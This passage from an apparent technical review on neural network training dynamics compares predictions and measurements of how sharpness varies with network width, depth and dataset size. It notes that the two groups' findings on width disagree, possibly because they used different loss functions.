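| Measurements by Cohen and colleagues | Less in wider networks | More in deeper networks | More with larger datasets |

The predictions about data have the most support. The predicted growth of Q with the number of examples matches what Cohen and colleagues measured, and the synthetic-label experiment varied the labels while keeping the inputs' statistics fixed. The formula's prediction about depth agrees with their measurements for datasets of ordinary size, but it includes an exception for very small ones.

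The effect of width on sharpness is unsettled. Cohen and colleagues trained tanh networks with 32 to 1,024 units per layer by gradient flow, using cross-entropy and five random starts at each width. The highest sharpness in a run fell as the width increased. This agrees with a theoretical result that networks whose outputs are scaled in a particular way behave like linear models as the width goes to infinity, and their Hessian stops changing during training. The trend appeared with both that scaling and the standard one. Yoo and colleagues trained tanh networks with squared loss and found no clear trend, so they left width out of their list of causes. Their formula does not predict a trend, but it comes from a model with one neuron per layer. Training the same networks with both losses would show whether the loss explains the disagreement.
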